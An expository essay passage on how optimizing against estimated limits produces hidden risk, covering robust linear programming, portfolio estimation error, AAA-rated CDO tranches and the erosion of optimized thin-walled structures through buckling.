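Ben-Tal and Nemirovski added the errors after the solver had finished, so the failures they found couldn't have come from selecting coefficients with convenient errors. The failures occurred because the solutions lay on the boundary and, where the failures were large, also because terms cancelled. In practice, the coefficients already contain errors when the program is solved, and the solution will tend to rely on activities whose use of a scarce resource has been underestimated. The true rate of failure could then be higher than one half, as it was for the haulier who chose among several bridges.

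### The robust counterpart

The remedy that Ben-Tal and Nemirovski propose is to build the uncertainty into the problem before solving it. The user specifies an uncertainty set U, which contains all the coefficient values considered possible. In the robust counterpart of the problem, a constraint aᵀx ≤ b becomes

aᵀx ≤ b for every a in U.

According to Nemirovski, this assumes that the decisions have to be fixed before the true data are known, that no violation is tolerable while the data lie in U, and that the decision-maker takes no responsibility for what happens if the data lie outside U.

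The new constraint is really infinitely many constraints, but it often reduces to a simple one. Suppose each coefficient can vary independently by a fraction ε in either direction. The worst case is then the one in which every error goes the wrong way, so the requirement becomes

Σⱼ aⱼxⱼ + ε Σⱼ|aⱼ||xⱼ| ≤ b.

The second sum is a safety margin that depends on the solution. It is larger for plans that rely on big cancelling terms, so the solver is less likely to choose them. Adding a few variables removes the absolute values and leaves an ordinary linear program.

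Ben-Tal and colleagues found that, at an uncertainty of 0.1%, this protection worsened the objective by less than 1% compared with the original optimum for every NETLIB problem. Constraint 372 helps explain why the loss can be so small. If the other constraints allow it, a planner could cover the worst case by raising x₈₈₀ by 105, or 0.1%, and leaving the seven uncertain terms unchanged. The original solver left out this increase because it would have brought no benefit with the given coefficients.

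Protection can worsen the objective by more than this. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski describe an antenna made of 40 concentric rings, each with a weight chosen by the designer. The signal has to stay between 0.9 and 1 in the wanted directions, and the aim is to minimize the strongest signal that leaks out elsewhere. The ordinary optimum has a leakage of 0.018. When they applied random errors of up to 0.1% to the weights, the leakage in 100 trials ranged from 97 to 536, so the rings' separate contributions must have been enormous before they cancelled. A robust design that allows every weight to take its worst value has a leakage of 0.110, which doesn't change when the errors are added. That is six times the leakage of the ordinary design, but the ordinary design works only if the weights are exact.

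### How much caution is enough

Critics usually object that worst-case sets guard against coincidences that practically never happen. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski themselves call the version with independent intervals "too conservative" when the errors are random. This conservatism grows with the number of terms. For n equally large terms with independent errors spread evenly over their intervals, the worst case lies √(3n) standard deviations from the mean. That is three standard deviations for three terms, a fairly ordinary margin, and about 17 for 100 terms.

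They recommend an ellipsoidal set instead, which gives a margin of Ω standard deviations of the whole sum. For normal errors, the chance of a violation is then at most exp(−Ω²/2), or about one in a million for Ω = 5.24. In the antenna example, such a set reduced the leakage from 0.110 to 0.065. But an ellipsoid can also be more cautious than the worst case requires. The random error in constraint 372 has a standard deviation of 35, so a margin of 5.24 standard deviations would be 183, well above the 105 needed for the worst case.

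In *The Price of Robustness*, Bertsimas and Sim (2004) let the user control how cautious the solution is by choosing a number Γ for each constraint. The solution must satisfy the constraint even if any Γ of its uncertain coefficients take their worst values while the others keep their estimated ones. Setting Γ = 0 gives the original problem, and setting Γ to the number of uncertain coefficients gives the full worst case. The problem remains a linear program for any Γ in this range. If the errors are independent, symmetric and bounded, the probability of violating a constraint with n uncertain coefficients is at most exp(−Γ²/(2n)). With 100 uncertain coefficients, Γ = 31 keeps this probability below 1%, and if each error can affect the constraint by the same amount, the safety margin is less than a third of the worst-case margin.

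For constraint 372, suppose again that the planner keeps the seven uncertain terms and provides the margin by raising x₈₈₀. With independent errors spread evenly up to 0.1%, the trade-off is:

| Coefficients protected (Γ) | Margin | Chance of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 53.7 | 6% |
| 2 | 78.1 | 0.3% |
| 7 | 104.9 | 0% |

Protecting only the two largest terms removes nearly all the risk for about three quarters of the full margin.

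All these savings depend on some knowledge of the probabilities, which Ben-Tal and colleagues doubt is usually available. PILOT4 describes one particular situation with fixed, unknown coefficients, so it is hard to say what a distribution of the true values around the listed ones would mean. They also regard some excess caution as an advantage, and compare it to making the bars of a railway bridge 30% to 50% thicker than calculated. Another option is to require the constraints to hold for a random sample of coefficients, but this also needs a distribution, and with 1,000 variables Campi and Garatti's formula calls for about 100,000 samples to guarantee a mean violation probability of 1%.

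The robust counterpart can also be too cautious because it doesn't allow decisions to change later. In an example of Nemirovski's, two quantities have to cover two uncertain demands that never add up to more than 1, though either could reach 1 by itself. The robust counterpart requires 1 unit for each, or 2 in total. If the quantities were stocks at two depots and a lorry could move goods between them once the demands were known, 1 unit in total would be enough.

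The uncertainty set can also be too small, since it is an estimate. If a planner protects constraint 372 against errors of 0.1% but the errors range up to 1%, the margin of 105 is only 0.3 standard deviations. The constraint then fails about 40% of the time, almost as often as with no protection.

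## Portfolios and credit ratings built to an estimated risk limit

Unlike the solver in Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's tests, an investor's optimizer works with estimates that already contain their errors, so it can favour those whose errors make a portfolio look better. For one common kind of portfolio, a short formula gives the size of the resulting bias.

### How a portfolio optimizer magnifies errors

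In mean-variance optimization, which the economist Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952, an investor chooses what share wᵢ of the money to put into each asset i. The expected return of the portfolio is Σᵢ wᵢμᵢ, where μᵢ is the expected return of asset i. Its risk is the variance

Σᵢⱼ wᵢ σᵢⱼ wⱼ,

where σᵢⱼ is the covariance of assets i and j, a measure of how far their returns move together. The square root of the variance is the volatility. The investor looks for the highest expected return at a given volatility, or for the lowest volatility at a given expected return.

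The investor has to estimate all these numbers, usually from past returns. Jagannathan and Ma (2002), in *Risk Reduction in Large Portfolios*, point out that 500 stocks have about 125,000 different variances and covariances. Even 900 months of returns, about as many as exist for US stocks, give fewer than four observations for each.

Michaud (1989), in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, argued that the main problem with Markowitz optimization is that it tends to maximize the effects of errors in its inputs. An asset looks attractive if its estimated return is too high or its estimated variance and covariances are too low. The optimizer puts too much money into such assets and too little into those with the opposite errors. This is the optimizer's curse with thousands of estimates instead of three. *Efficient Asset Management* (1998), a later summary of Michaud's case, describes the result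 as "a molehill of garbage in, a mountain of garbage out". Michaud did not recommend abandoning the method, and the 1989 article rates it above many ad hoc techniques because it combines a client's constraints with the available information in one procedure.

In *Computing Efficient Frontiers using Estimated Parameters*, Broadie simulates 24 months of returns for five securities whose true expected returns range from 0.6% to 2.2% a month. The third security did unusually well, so its estimated return was 4.2% a month, although its true expected return was 1.4%. An optimizer that maximized only estimated return put all the money into this security, even though another security had a true expected return of 2.2%. The portfolio with the lowest estimated variance, by contrast, came close to the one with the lowest true variance.

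Expected returns cause more trouble than variances because they are harder to estimate. The third security had a monthly volatility of 9.5%, so its average return over 24 months has a standard error of 1.9 percentage points. That is more than the gap in expected return between the best and worst of the five securities. The same 24 months of data give the volatility to within about a seventh of its value.

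### Predicted risk and true risk

Pafka and Kondor (2002), in *Noisy Covariance Matrices and Portfolio Optimization II*, left out expected returns to study errors in the covariances alone. They chose a true covariance matrix for n assets, simulated T periods of returns from it, and estimated the matrix from those returns. They then used the estimate to find the portfolio with the lowest variance, requiring only that the weights add up to one.

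The predicted risk is the chosen portfolio's volatility calculated from the estimated matrix, and the true risk is its volatility calculated from the true matrix. Pafka and Kondor also simulated a second period of the same length and measured the realized risk, which is the volatility an investor holding the portfolio would have observed. The table gives predicted and true risk for truly uncorrelated assets, as multiples of the lowest risk attainable with perfect knowledge.

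| Assets (n) | Periods (T) | Predicted risk | True risk | Realized risk divided by predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 600 | 0.92 | 1.09 | 1.19 |
| 500 | 3,000 | 0.91 | 1.09 | 1.20 |
| 500 | 1,500 | 0.81 | 1.22 | 1.49 |
| 500 | 750 | 0.57 | 1.73 | 3.00 |

The first two rows are nearly the same because the bias depends on the ratio r = n/T and hardly at all on the number of assets. For large n and T, the predicted risk is √(1 − r) times the lowest attainable risk, and the true risk is 1/√(1 − r) times it. True risk therefore exceeds predicted risk by a factor of

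1/(1 − r).

A second set of simulations, in which all the assets tended to rise and fall with one market, gave almost identical ratios (1.20 for 500 assets and 3,000 periods, and 2.97 for 500 assets and 750 periods).

The formulas come from the spread of the estimated variances. Suppose the assets are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. Then every combination of assets whose squared weights add up to one also has a true variance of 1. In a finite sample, the estimated variances λ of such combinations range from (1 − √r)² to (1 + √r)², or from 0.14 to 2.66 when r = 0.4. The optimal weights depend on the inverse of the estimated matrix, so the optimizer weights the principal combinations in proportion to 1/λ. It therefore puts the most weight on the combinations that look safest only because of sampling error.

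Let ρ(λ) be the distribution of the estimated variances across these principal combinations. Relative to the lowest attainable variance, the portfolio's predicted variance is 1/∫(ρ/λ)dλ and its true variance is ∫(ρ/λ²)dλ divided by the square of ∫(ρ/λ)dλ. For large samples, ∫(ρ/λ)dλ is 1/(1 − r) and ∫(ρ/λ²)dλ is 1/(1 − r)³. The predicted variance is therefore 1 − r and the true variance is 1/(1 − r). The formulas for risk are the square roots of these variances.

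More simply, the predicted variance is optimistic because the optimizer can adjust n − 1 weights freely, and each fits a little of the noise in the T observations. On average, this lowers it by a fraction (n − 1)/T. In Campi and Garatti's theorem, each extra decision variable likewise adds a fixed amount to the mean violation.

Pafka and Kondor then ran a control to separate the optimizer's contribution from the noise. They fixed the weights in advance, with equal amounts in every asset, and measured the portfolio's risk with the same kind of noisy matrix. With 100 assets and only 100 periods, the measured risk averaged 1.00 times the true risk, with a standard deviation of 0.07. For an optimized portfolio with n = T, the formula gives a predicted risk of zero. Bouchaud and Potters (2009), in *Financial Applications of Random Matrix Theory*, confirm that the estimate is unbiased for any weights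 chosen independently of the data. The same matrix is therefore adequate for measuring the risk of an existing portfolio but badly misleading for building a new one, which helps to explain why banks could keep using such matrices for risk management.

Real stocks gave a somewhat larger bias. Pafka and Kondor took daily returns on 400 major US stocks from 1991 to 1996, divided into four groups of 100. They optimized each group on the first 600 days and measured its risk on the next 600. Realized risk was 1.36 times predicted risk, compared with 1.19 in the simulations. When they swapped the two periods, the ratio was 1.44, so a general rise in volatility wasn't the reason. When they assigned alternate days to the two samples, so that both covered the same market conditions, the ratio fell to 1.22. Selection among noisy estimates accounts for nearly all of that 22% excess. The rest of the original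 gap probably came from volatilities and correlations that changed over time, which would make any estimate from past data less accurate.

### A 10% cap on volatility

Many funds maximize expected return subject to a cap on risk, instead of minimizing risk as in the previous case. Bouchaud and Potters give the same ratio of 1/(1 − r) for this problem, whatever the true correlations, as long as returns are independent over time and the investor takes the expected returns as given.

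Suppose a fund may have a volatility of at most 10% a year and can hold cash or borrow. More money in risky assets always raises the expected return, so the cap is active. The fund estimates the covariances of 100 assets from 250 days of returns, about one trading year. Then r = 100/250 = 0.4, and the portfolio that appears to have a volatility of 10% really has one of

10% / (1 − 0.4) = 16.7%.

Part of the excess arises because no portfolio can provide the fund's expected return at 10% volatility. Even with perfect knowledge of the covariances, the lowest possible volatility for that return is 10%/√0.6, or 12.9%. The remaining 3.8 percentage points come from holding the wrong mix of assets.

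This fund breaks its cap almost every time, whereas the lorry loaded to its bridge's estimated limit was too heavy half the time. In Pafka and Kondor's simulations with 100 assets and 600 periods, the ratio of realized to predicted risk had a mean of 1.19 and a standard deviation of only 0.05, so a ratio of one is nearly four standard deviations below the mean. With 250 days the bias is larger.

A fund is like the lorry if it chooses its mix before seeing the data and uses them only to decide how much of the mix to hold. The standard error of its volatility estimate is about 4.5% of the true value. If it scales the mix until the estimate reaches 10%, the true volatility will usually lie between 9.6% and 10.5%, and will exceed 10% about half the time. Both funds have the same data and are held at the cap, so nearly all of the difference between their true volatilities, roughly 10% and 16.7%,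 is a selection effect.

The bias depends strongly on how many assets the fund considers. With 250 days of data and a cap of 10%, the formula gives:

| Number of assets | True volatility |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10.4% |
| 50 | 12.5% |
| 100 | 16.7% |
| 200 | 50% |

With 250 assets or more, the optimizer can find portfolios with no estimated risk at all, and the cap no longer limits anything.

If the fund knows the formula, it can correct for the bias by capping estimated volatility at 6% instead of 10%. This brings the true volatility back to 10% but makes the position and its expected return 40% smaller. More data would also improve the mix. To reduce the excess to 5%, the fund would need 2,100 days of data for its 100 assets, which is more than eight years, and the covariances may well change during that time. Bouchaud and Potters report that estimates understate risk even more when extreme returns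 are more common than a normal distribution implies, as they are in most markets, so the correction is then too small.

### How much the errors cost investors

In a 2006 article, the financial economist Mark Kritzman dismissed talk of error maximization as hype. *Error Maximization*, a chapter of *A Practitioner's Guide to Asset Allocation*, makes the same case. It concedes that an optimizer puts too much money into assets whose estimates are too favorable, and that adding asset classes usually makes the problem worse. But if two assets have similar returns and risks, confusing them hardly affects the investor's prospects, even though it changes the weights a great deal. The chapter concludes that optimization is reasonably robust for dividing money among asset classes.

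Kritzman's main example used the stock indices of eight countries with nearly equal expected returns. In a comment on the article, Michaud (2019) repeated the example with estimates from 60 simulated months. Michaud scored each portfolio by its utility, which is the expected return less a penalty for risk. At a medium aversion to risk, the optimized portfolio scored 3.3 with perfect knowledge but averaged 1.3 with estimates. A portfolio with equal amounts in all eight countries scored 3.0. In a second example, with four very different assets, optimizing and equal weighting scored about the same. Michaud's firm promotes a rival method of optimization, but the simulation follows a standard design that others could repeat.

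These results conflict less than the exchange suggests. With eight assets and 60 months of data, Pafka and Kondor's formula puts the true risk of a minimum-variance portfolio only 7% above the lowest attainable, so errors in the covariances do little harm in Kritzman's setting. The large loss in Michaud's simulation presumably comes from errors in the expected returns, which 60 months of data can't determine. Kritzman's argument also concerns the quality of the decision. A portfolio of close substitutes may be nearly as good as the best one but riskier than estimated, so a fund that holds it may exceed its risk limit.

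In a broader 2009 comparison, Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal tested 14 optimizing methods against the 1/N rule, which puts an equal amount into each of N assets and so uses no estimates. None of the methods beat the rule consistently across seven sets of data. Analysts typically use about 120 months of data, but in simulations based on US stock returns, ordinary mean-variance optimization needed more than 3,000 months to do better than the rule with 25 assets, and more than 6,000 with 50.

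Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, replied that the rule appears to succeed because expected returns are estimated from short, recent samples, which often give implausible numbers. In their tests, optimized portfolios usually won, even with naive inputs. Both sides blame the estimates of expected return but disagree about whether investors can obtain better ones.

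### A "wrong" constraint that reduces risk

The 1/N rule protects an investor from estimation error by ruling out optimization altogether. Milder restrictions can also help, such as the ban on short sales that Jagannathan and Ma studied. An investor sells a stock short by borrowing it and selling it, which gives it a negative weight in the portfolio. The portfolio with the lowest true variance usually includes many short positions, because they cancel the risk that all stocks share. The ban is wrong in the sense that it excludes this portfolio, and it would only hurt an investor who knew the covariances.

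An investor who has to estimate them may gain. Let Sᵢⱼ be the estimated covariance of stocks i and j, and let λᵢ be the multiplier, or shadow price, of the ban for stock i. It is zero for every stock in the portfolio and positive for those that the optimizer would rather sell short. Jagannathan and Ma proved that the portfolio with the ban is also the minimum-variance portfolio without the ban, if one replaces each estimated covariance by

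Sᵢⱼ − λᵢ − λⱼ.

The ban thus has the same effect as lowering the estimated covariances of the stocks that the optimizer would otherwise sell short most heavily. These stocks have the highest estimates, which are the most likely to be too high. In *A Note on "Risk reduction in large portfolios"*, Jagannathan, Ma and Zhang later corrected a proof that also covers upper limits on the weights, but the result for short sales stands.

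Whether the ban helps depends on how good the estimates are. Jagannathan and Ma simulated stocks whose covariances resembled those on the New York Stock Exchange, and compared the true volatility of the minimum-variance portfolio with and without the ban:

| Stocks | Months of data | Effect of the ban on true risk |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60 | 17% lower |
| 30 | 360 | 8% higher |
| 30 | covariances known | 10% higher |
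| 300 | 360 | 25% lower |
| 300 | covariances known | 79% higher |

With 300 stocks and 360 months of data, Pafka and Kondor's formula implies that estimation error multiplies the risk of the unrestricted portfolio by about 2.4. Jagannathan and Ma's figures imply that it adds only about 6% when short selling is banned. The ban rules out a much safer portfolio, but the optimizer couldn't have found that portfolio with these data anyway. In Jagannathan and Ma's simulations with 300 such stocks, the ban starts to do harm at about 450 months of data.

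They also tested the ban on real stocks. Every April from 1968 to 1998, they drew 500 large US stocks at random, estimated the covariances from the previous 60 months, and held the resulting portfolio for a year. Without the ban, the problem has no useful solution, because with more stocks than months many portfolios have an estimated risk of zero. With the ban, the portfolio had a volatility of 12.4% a year, compared with 17.5% for equal amounts in all 500 stocks. The ban did slight harm when the covariances were estimated with more refined methods. For example, with a method that pulls the sample covariances towards a simpler model, volatility was 10.8% without the ban and 12.3% with it.

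An optimizer will push against both a ban on short sales and a cap on volatility, but only the cap depends on an estimate. The ban applies to the portfolio's weights, which the investor knows exactly, so errors in the data can't make a short position look permitted. The cap applies to a consequence of those weights that the investor can only estimate, so errors in the data can make a portfolio that exceeds the cap appear to satisfy it. These errors understate volatility most for the portfolios that the optimizer is most likely to select.

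This explains why an active constraint isn't necessarily dangerous. In the real-stock test, the ban on short sales was active for about 476 of the 500 stocks, and it made the portfolio safer. But an exact limit on decisions can't guarantee a particular level of risk. The portfolio's volatility was 12.4%, and it could have been much higher under the same ban in a worse period for stocks. The ban reduces the optimizer's freedom to exploit errors, but an investor who needs volatility to stay below a certain figure still has to estimate it.

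### Risk limits tested on recent data

Many funds limit their value at risk, the loss they expect to exceed on only a given small share of days. Nguyen (2026), in *Multi-period Value-at-Risk Constrained Portfolio Optimization via DC Programming*, optimized portfolios of 30 NASDAQ stocks and 30 stocks from the S&P 500 index, using prices from August 2022 to August 2026. The limit allowed a daily loss of more than 2% on at most 5% of days. On each of 749 days, Nguyen generated 500 scenarios from the previous 252 returns, found a portfolio that met the limit in those scenarios, and recorded how it then performed. The tests did not allow short sales.

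The optimized portfolios satisfied the limit in the scenarios more than 99% of the time. On the following days, losses on the NASDAQ portfolios exceeded 2% about 9.5% of the time, nearly twice the permitted rate. For the S&P 500 portfolios, the rate was about 5.3%. Equally weighted portfolios, which Nguyen didn't adjust to the limit, had rates of 3.5% for the NASDAQ stocks and 0.7% for the S&P 500 stocks.

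On the S&P 500, the optimizer did roughly what it should with a well-estimated limit. Simple diversification left most of the permitted risk unused, and the optimizer used that risk to get higher returns. On the NASDAQ, the limit failed, but the test can't show how much of the failure came from selection and how much from changes in the market. Nguyen doesn't report how often the limit was active. The NASDAQ violation was profitable in this period, since the optimized portfolios roughly tripled in value while the equally weighted ones less than doubled.

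Wang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Portfolio Selection by Joint Estimation-Robustness Optimization with the Return and Risk Constraints*, tested how large a safety margin such limits need. They built robust portfolios of 485 S&P 500 stocks with a return target and a risk limit, and varied the size of the uncertainty set around the estimated returns. Each estimate used three years of weekly data, and results were measured over the following two years. Portfolios met both the target and the limit when the size was between 0.003 and 0.047. Below that range the risk exceeded its limit, and above it the return fell short. The range is wide, but it was identified from the later returns, which an investor doesn't have when choosing the margin. In a related model that sets the margin within the optimization, the return target was almost always active, while the risk limit was sometimes slack.

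### Loans arranged to earn a AAA rating

In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, banks designed securities to meet the estimated risk limit for a AAA rating, the highest grade credit rating agencies award. Many investors wanted or were required to hold AAA securities, but few companies were safe enough to issue them. Banks could make more out of ordinary loans.

The bank pools a large number of loans, such as mortgages, and then sells claims on the pool in layers, or tranches, which take losses in a fixed order. The junior tranche absorbs the first losses. The middle tranche loses money only after the junior one has lost everything, and the senior tranche only after the middle one has. The senior tranche can therefore be much safer than the loans behind it. Such a security is called a collateralized debt obligation, or CDO.

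How safe it is depends on whether the loans default together. A standard model assumes that each borrower defaults when a normally distributed measure of financial health falls below some threshold, and that these measures have a correlation ρ across borrowers. If every loan has a default probability p and the pool is very large, the probability that more than a share x of the loans default is

1 − Φ( [√(1 − ρ) Φ⁻¹(x) − Φ⁻¹(p)] / √ρ ).

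Suppose each loan defaults with a probability of 5%, lenders recover half of a defaulted loan, and a AAA rating requires that a tranche's chance of any loss be at most 0.1%. If the rating agency estimates the correlation at 0.1, it calculates a 0.1% chance that more than 24% of the loans default, which would cost the pool more than 12% of its value. The senior tranche can then make up 88% of the pool and just qualify. AAA securities sell at a higher price, so the bank has an incentive to make the tranche exactly that large, and the constraint is then active.

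Now suppose the true correlation is 0.2. The average loss on the pool is still 2.5%, because correlation doesn't affect how many loans default on average. But large losses become more likely, and the chance of a loss on the senior tranche rises from 0.1% to 1.2%, twelve times the limit. If the default probability is also 7% instead of 5%, the chance is 2.9%. If the senior tranche had been smaller, with the lower tranches covering the first 20% of losses instead of 12%, its chance of a loss would have stayed below 0.1% at a correlation of 0.2 and a default probability of 5%.

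Banks also bought middle tranches from many pools, combined them into a new pool, and cut that pool into tranches, most of which again received a AAA rating. Suppose the middle tranche in the example covers losses between 5.9% and 12%, so it has an estimated 5% chance of losing money. An analyst who treats a pool of such tranches like a pool of ordinary loans, with a default probability of 5% and a correlation of 0.1, will again allow a senior tranche of 88% of the pool.

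But each middle tranche already rests on a large, diversified pool, so little can hurt it except a general downturn, and a downturn hurts all of them together. If one common factor drives all the pools, the errors are much larger:

| Security | Estimated chance of a loss | True chance if the correlation is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Middle tranche | 5% | 9.6% |
| Senior tranche | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| Senior tranche of pooled middle tranches | 0.1% | 7% |

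The last figure would have been 3% even if the correlation of 0.1 between borrowers had been right, because the analyst's main mistake was to treat the middle tranches as separate risks.

In *The Economics of Structured Finance* (2009), Joshua Coval, Jakub Jurek and Erik Stafford showed that tranching amplifies errors in estimated default risks and correlations, and that repeated tranching amplifies them further. They concluded that most tranched securities could have earned their ratings only if the rating agencies were extraordinarily confident in their estimates.

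The agencies had little reason for such confidence. Lenders' records on risky mortgages came mostly from years when US house prices were rising, and borrowers in difficulty can usually sell or refinance a house that has gained value. The data therefore contained almost no information about how these mortgages would perform if prices fell nationally, the one event that could threaten a senior tranche. The accuracy claim also holds here, because the estimates were least accurate for the outcomes that decided the rating.

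Later losses were consistent with the difference between one round of tranching and two. In a 2018 study, Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig found that AAA-rated mortgage securities issued without a government guarantee had lost 2.3% on average by the end of 2013. That is far more than a AAA rating should allow, but tranching still provided most of its intended protection. CDOs made from tranches of other securities did much worse. Larry Cordell, Yilin Huang and Meredith Williams estimated in 2011 that write-downs would reach $420 billion of the $641 billion issued, or 65%.

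### Estimation error and incentives

Unlike a fund that breaks its own volatility cap, the rating agencies had a motive to be lenient, because the banks that issued the securities paid for the ratings and could hire another agency. A high failure rate among AAA securities therefore does not by itself show that optimization against honest estimates was at fault.

In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012), John Griffin and Dragon Yongjun Tang compared the AAA share of 916 CDOs with the share that a leading agency's own model would have allowed. The agency had frequently approved a larger AAA share than its model allowed. These adjustments were hard to explain by the features of the deals, and they were largest where the model allowed the smallest AAA share. CDOs with larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely. Before April 2007, 91% of the AAA-rated CDOs met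 only the agency's default standard for AA, the next grade down. After accounting for both the adjustments and the weaker default standard, Griffin and Tang concluded that the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a rating of BBB, several grades lower.

The approved AAA shares didn't match the model's output, so the model's errors weren't the whole problem. The agency's adjustments also loosened the limit itself. They don't prove a motive, since an analyst may honestly believe that a model is too strict. But honest corrections should have made the ratings more accurate, and these adjustments were followed by worse downgrades.

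Incentives can also create a selection effect even when every estimate is honest. Suppose three agencies assess the same pool with independent, unbiased errors, and the bank publishes only the most favourable rating. The published rating will be too generous on average, because choosing the most favourable one tends to select an error in the bank's favour. The bank can also choose which loans go into the pool. Among loans that a rating model treats as equally safe, those with the highest interest rates bring in the most money, and their rates are often higher because the lender saw a risk that the model leaves out.

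## Engineering structures and safety factors

Structural engineers also work with estimated limits, and they keep a margin below them. The margin is usually expressed as a safety factor, the ratio of a structure's capacity to the load they expect it to bear. If a bridge can carry 60 tonnes and its posted limit is 40, its safety factor is 1.5.

American and European rules for large aeroplanes both use a safety factor of 1.5. The structure must bear the limit load, which is the highest load engineers expect in service, without lasting deformation. It must also bear the limit load multiplied by this factor, called the ultimate load, for three seconds without failing.

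### What the factor has to cover

The extra thickness of the bars in Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's railway bridge has to cover variation in loads and materials, possible errors in the calculation, and any dangers that nobody thought of. A gust may be stronger than any on record, for example, and some batches of metal are weaker than others.

A single number can't tell these sources of error apart. Suppose a structure's capacity R and its load S are independent and normally distributed, with means μ and standard deviations σ. The probability of failure is then Φ(−β), where

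β = (μ_R − μ_S) / √(σ_R² + σ_S²)

is the reliability index. Take an average load of 100 and an average capacity of 150, which gives a safety factor of 1.5. If both have a standard deviation of 10, β is 3.5 and the probability of failure is 0.02%. If the capacity has a standard deviation of 30, β falls to 1.6 and the probability rises to 5.7%, although the safety factor is the same.

Partial factors reduce this problem by giving each source of uncertainty its own margin. The Eurocodes, the European standards for structural design, generally multiply permanent loads such as a building's own weight by 1.35, and variable loads such as wind by 1.5. They divide the strength of concrete by 1.5 and the strength of reinforcing steel, which varies less, by 1.15. For ordinary buildings the target is a reliability index of 3.8 over 50 years, or a failure probability of about 7 in 100,000. This probability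 is for setting the factors and does not predict how many buildings will collapse, because it leaves out gross human errors.

A designer who minimizes weight will reduce the safety factor to exactly 1.5, the minimum the rules allow. The optimized design therefore still lies on the constraint boundary, but the safety factor has moved that boundary inwards. An ordinary error in the estimate now uses up part of the margin instead of causing failure half the time. How much protection remains depends on whether optimization changes the size of the error or its effect on the structure, as it often does for thin-walled structures.

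### Why light structures buckle in two ways at once

Thin walls usually fail by buckling. Bushnell, in *Shell Buckling*, explains that a thin wall is far stiffer against squeezing than against bending. Under compression it stores a great deal of energy without deforming much, and if it can release that energy by bending, it may collapse suddenly.

A hollow column can buckle overall, by bowing along its whole length, or locally, when its walls ripple. If a square tube's length and weight are fixed, increasing its width b makes its walls thinner. The wider tube is harder to bow because its material is farther from the centre, and its overall buckling load grows as b². But its wide, thin walls ripple more easily, and its local buckling load falls as 1/b⁴. Making the tube 10% wider raises the overall buckling load by 21% and lowers the local buckling load by 32%.

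The tube fails at the lower of its overall and local buckling loads. Widening it raises the overall buckling load but lowers the local one, so the tube is strongest at the width where the two are equal. The same happens in more complicated structures. Lillico, Butler and colleagues write in *Optimum Design and Testing of a Post-Buckled Stiffened Panel* that minimizing the mass of an aerospace panel typically makes its local and overall buckling loads almost equal, and that such a panel is likely to be highly unstable once it buckles.

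The two kinds of buckling reinforce each other. No real column is perfectly straight, and a small initial bow w₀ grows under a load P by about

w₀ / (P_c/P − 1),

where P_c is the buckling load of a perfect column. At half the buckling load, the bow has doubled. At 90% of it, the bow has grown by nine times its original size. The wall on the inside of the bow then carries more than its share of the load and ripples early. A rippled wall is less stiff, which lowers the column's overall buckling load, and that makes the bow grow faster still. If the local buckling load is much higher than the overall one, the column bows before its walls ripple, and this feedback matters much less.

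Van der Neut analysed this process in *The interaction of buckling and column failure of thin-walled compression members* (1968), using an idealized column with two load-bearing flanges and two rigid webs. The loss of strength was large when the two buckling loads were nearly equal, and the column could fail explosively. Other work surveyed in *Mode Interaction in Structures* found a loss of strength in wide stiffened panels, even though neither kind of buckling is dangerous there by itself. A plate that only ripples can carry more than its buckling load, and a panel that only bows overall can go on carrying about the same load.

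### The erosion of optimum designs

J. M. T. Thompson and W. J. Supple called this loss of strength "erosion" in *Erosion of Optimum Designs by Compound Branching Phenomena* (1973), and Thompson and Giles Hunt followed with *Dangers of Structural Optimization* (1974). Dubina and Ungureanu (2014) define erosion as the difference between the buckling load of a perfect structure and the highest load the real one can bear.

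Shen and Wadee (2017), in *Imperfection sensitivity of thin-walled rectangular hollow section struts susceptible to interactive buckling*, calculated how much small imperfections weaken a hollow steel column with a cross-section of 60 by 120 mm and walls 1 mm thick. At a length of 4.8 metres, its overall buckling load is 22.7 kilonewtons and its local buckling load is 24.6 kilonewtons, about 8% higher. A bow of one thousandth of the length, the Eurocode tolerance, reduces the column's strength by about 25%. If the walls also have ripples at the permitted limit of 0.6 mm, the column loses more than 30%. The calculation treats the steel as perfectly elastic, and a separate finite-element model (which divides a structure into many small pieces) gave similar results.

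More careful manufacturing helps less than one would expect. In the curve Shen and Wadee fitted to their results, the loss grows with the cube root of the size of the imperfections, so making the column eight times straighter and smoother only halves the loss. Even when the imperfections are one sixtieth of the permitted size, with a bow of less than a tenth of a millimetre, the curve gives a loss of about 9%.

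The Dutch engineer Warner Koiter had derived a milder version of this rule in his 1945 thesis. For a large class of structures that become unstable when they buckle, the loss grows with the two-thirds power of the imperfection. Kouhia, Pajunen and Poutala (2016), in *On optimisation of structures under stability constraints*, apply it to a column that can fail by either buckling or crushing. Their "naive" optimization minimizes the column's cost, which they assume is proportional to its volume and material strength, and makes both failure loads equal to the design load.

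Their basic model, which ignores the effect of compression on bending strength, shows what this does to a column 20 times as long as it is wide. If the column leans by one millimetre per metre, it loses 20% of its buckling load. With a material twice as strong, the buckling load is the same but crushing sets in much later, and the same lean costs only 14%. (These figures come from solving the model's equations directly. The short formula that Kouhia and colleagues print for the sensitivity leaves out a cube root and makes the loss look much larger.)

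In these examples, optimization brings the design to its limit and also makes it lose more strength to a building error of the same size, even though nobody has selected a favourable error. This sensitivity most resembles the effect of the large cancelling terms in constraint 372 of the PILOT4 problem, which multiplied a small error in the coefficients nearly 4,500 times. None of the three claims about boundaries, selection and accuracy quite describes this effect.

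It is less clear how much this erosion matters in practice. Shen and Wadee note that Koiter and Pignataro thought the classical formulas might overstate it, except for vanishingly small imperfections. Despite the erosion, an optimized structure can be stronger than an ordinary one of the same weight. The tests in *Experimental investigation of local flexural interactive buckling of cold formed steel* (2018) included optimized columns that carried up to 26% more load than standard ones made from the same amount of material. As with Kritzman's portfolios, an optimized design may be a good choice even when its predicted strength is too high.

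Making the two loads exactly equal may gain little, however. Shen and Wadee describe charts in which René Maquoi and Charles Massonnet plotted the strength of square box columns of constant weight with realistic imperfections. Theory predicts a sharp peak in strength for perfect columns, but the peak for these imperfect columns was almost flat. A designer could therefore keep the two buckling loads well apart and lose very little strength.

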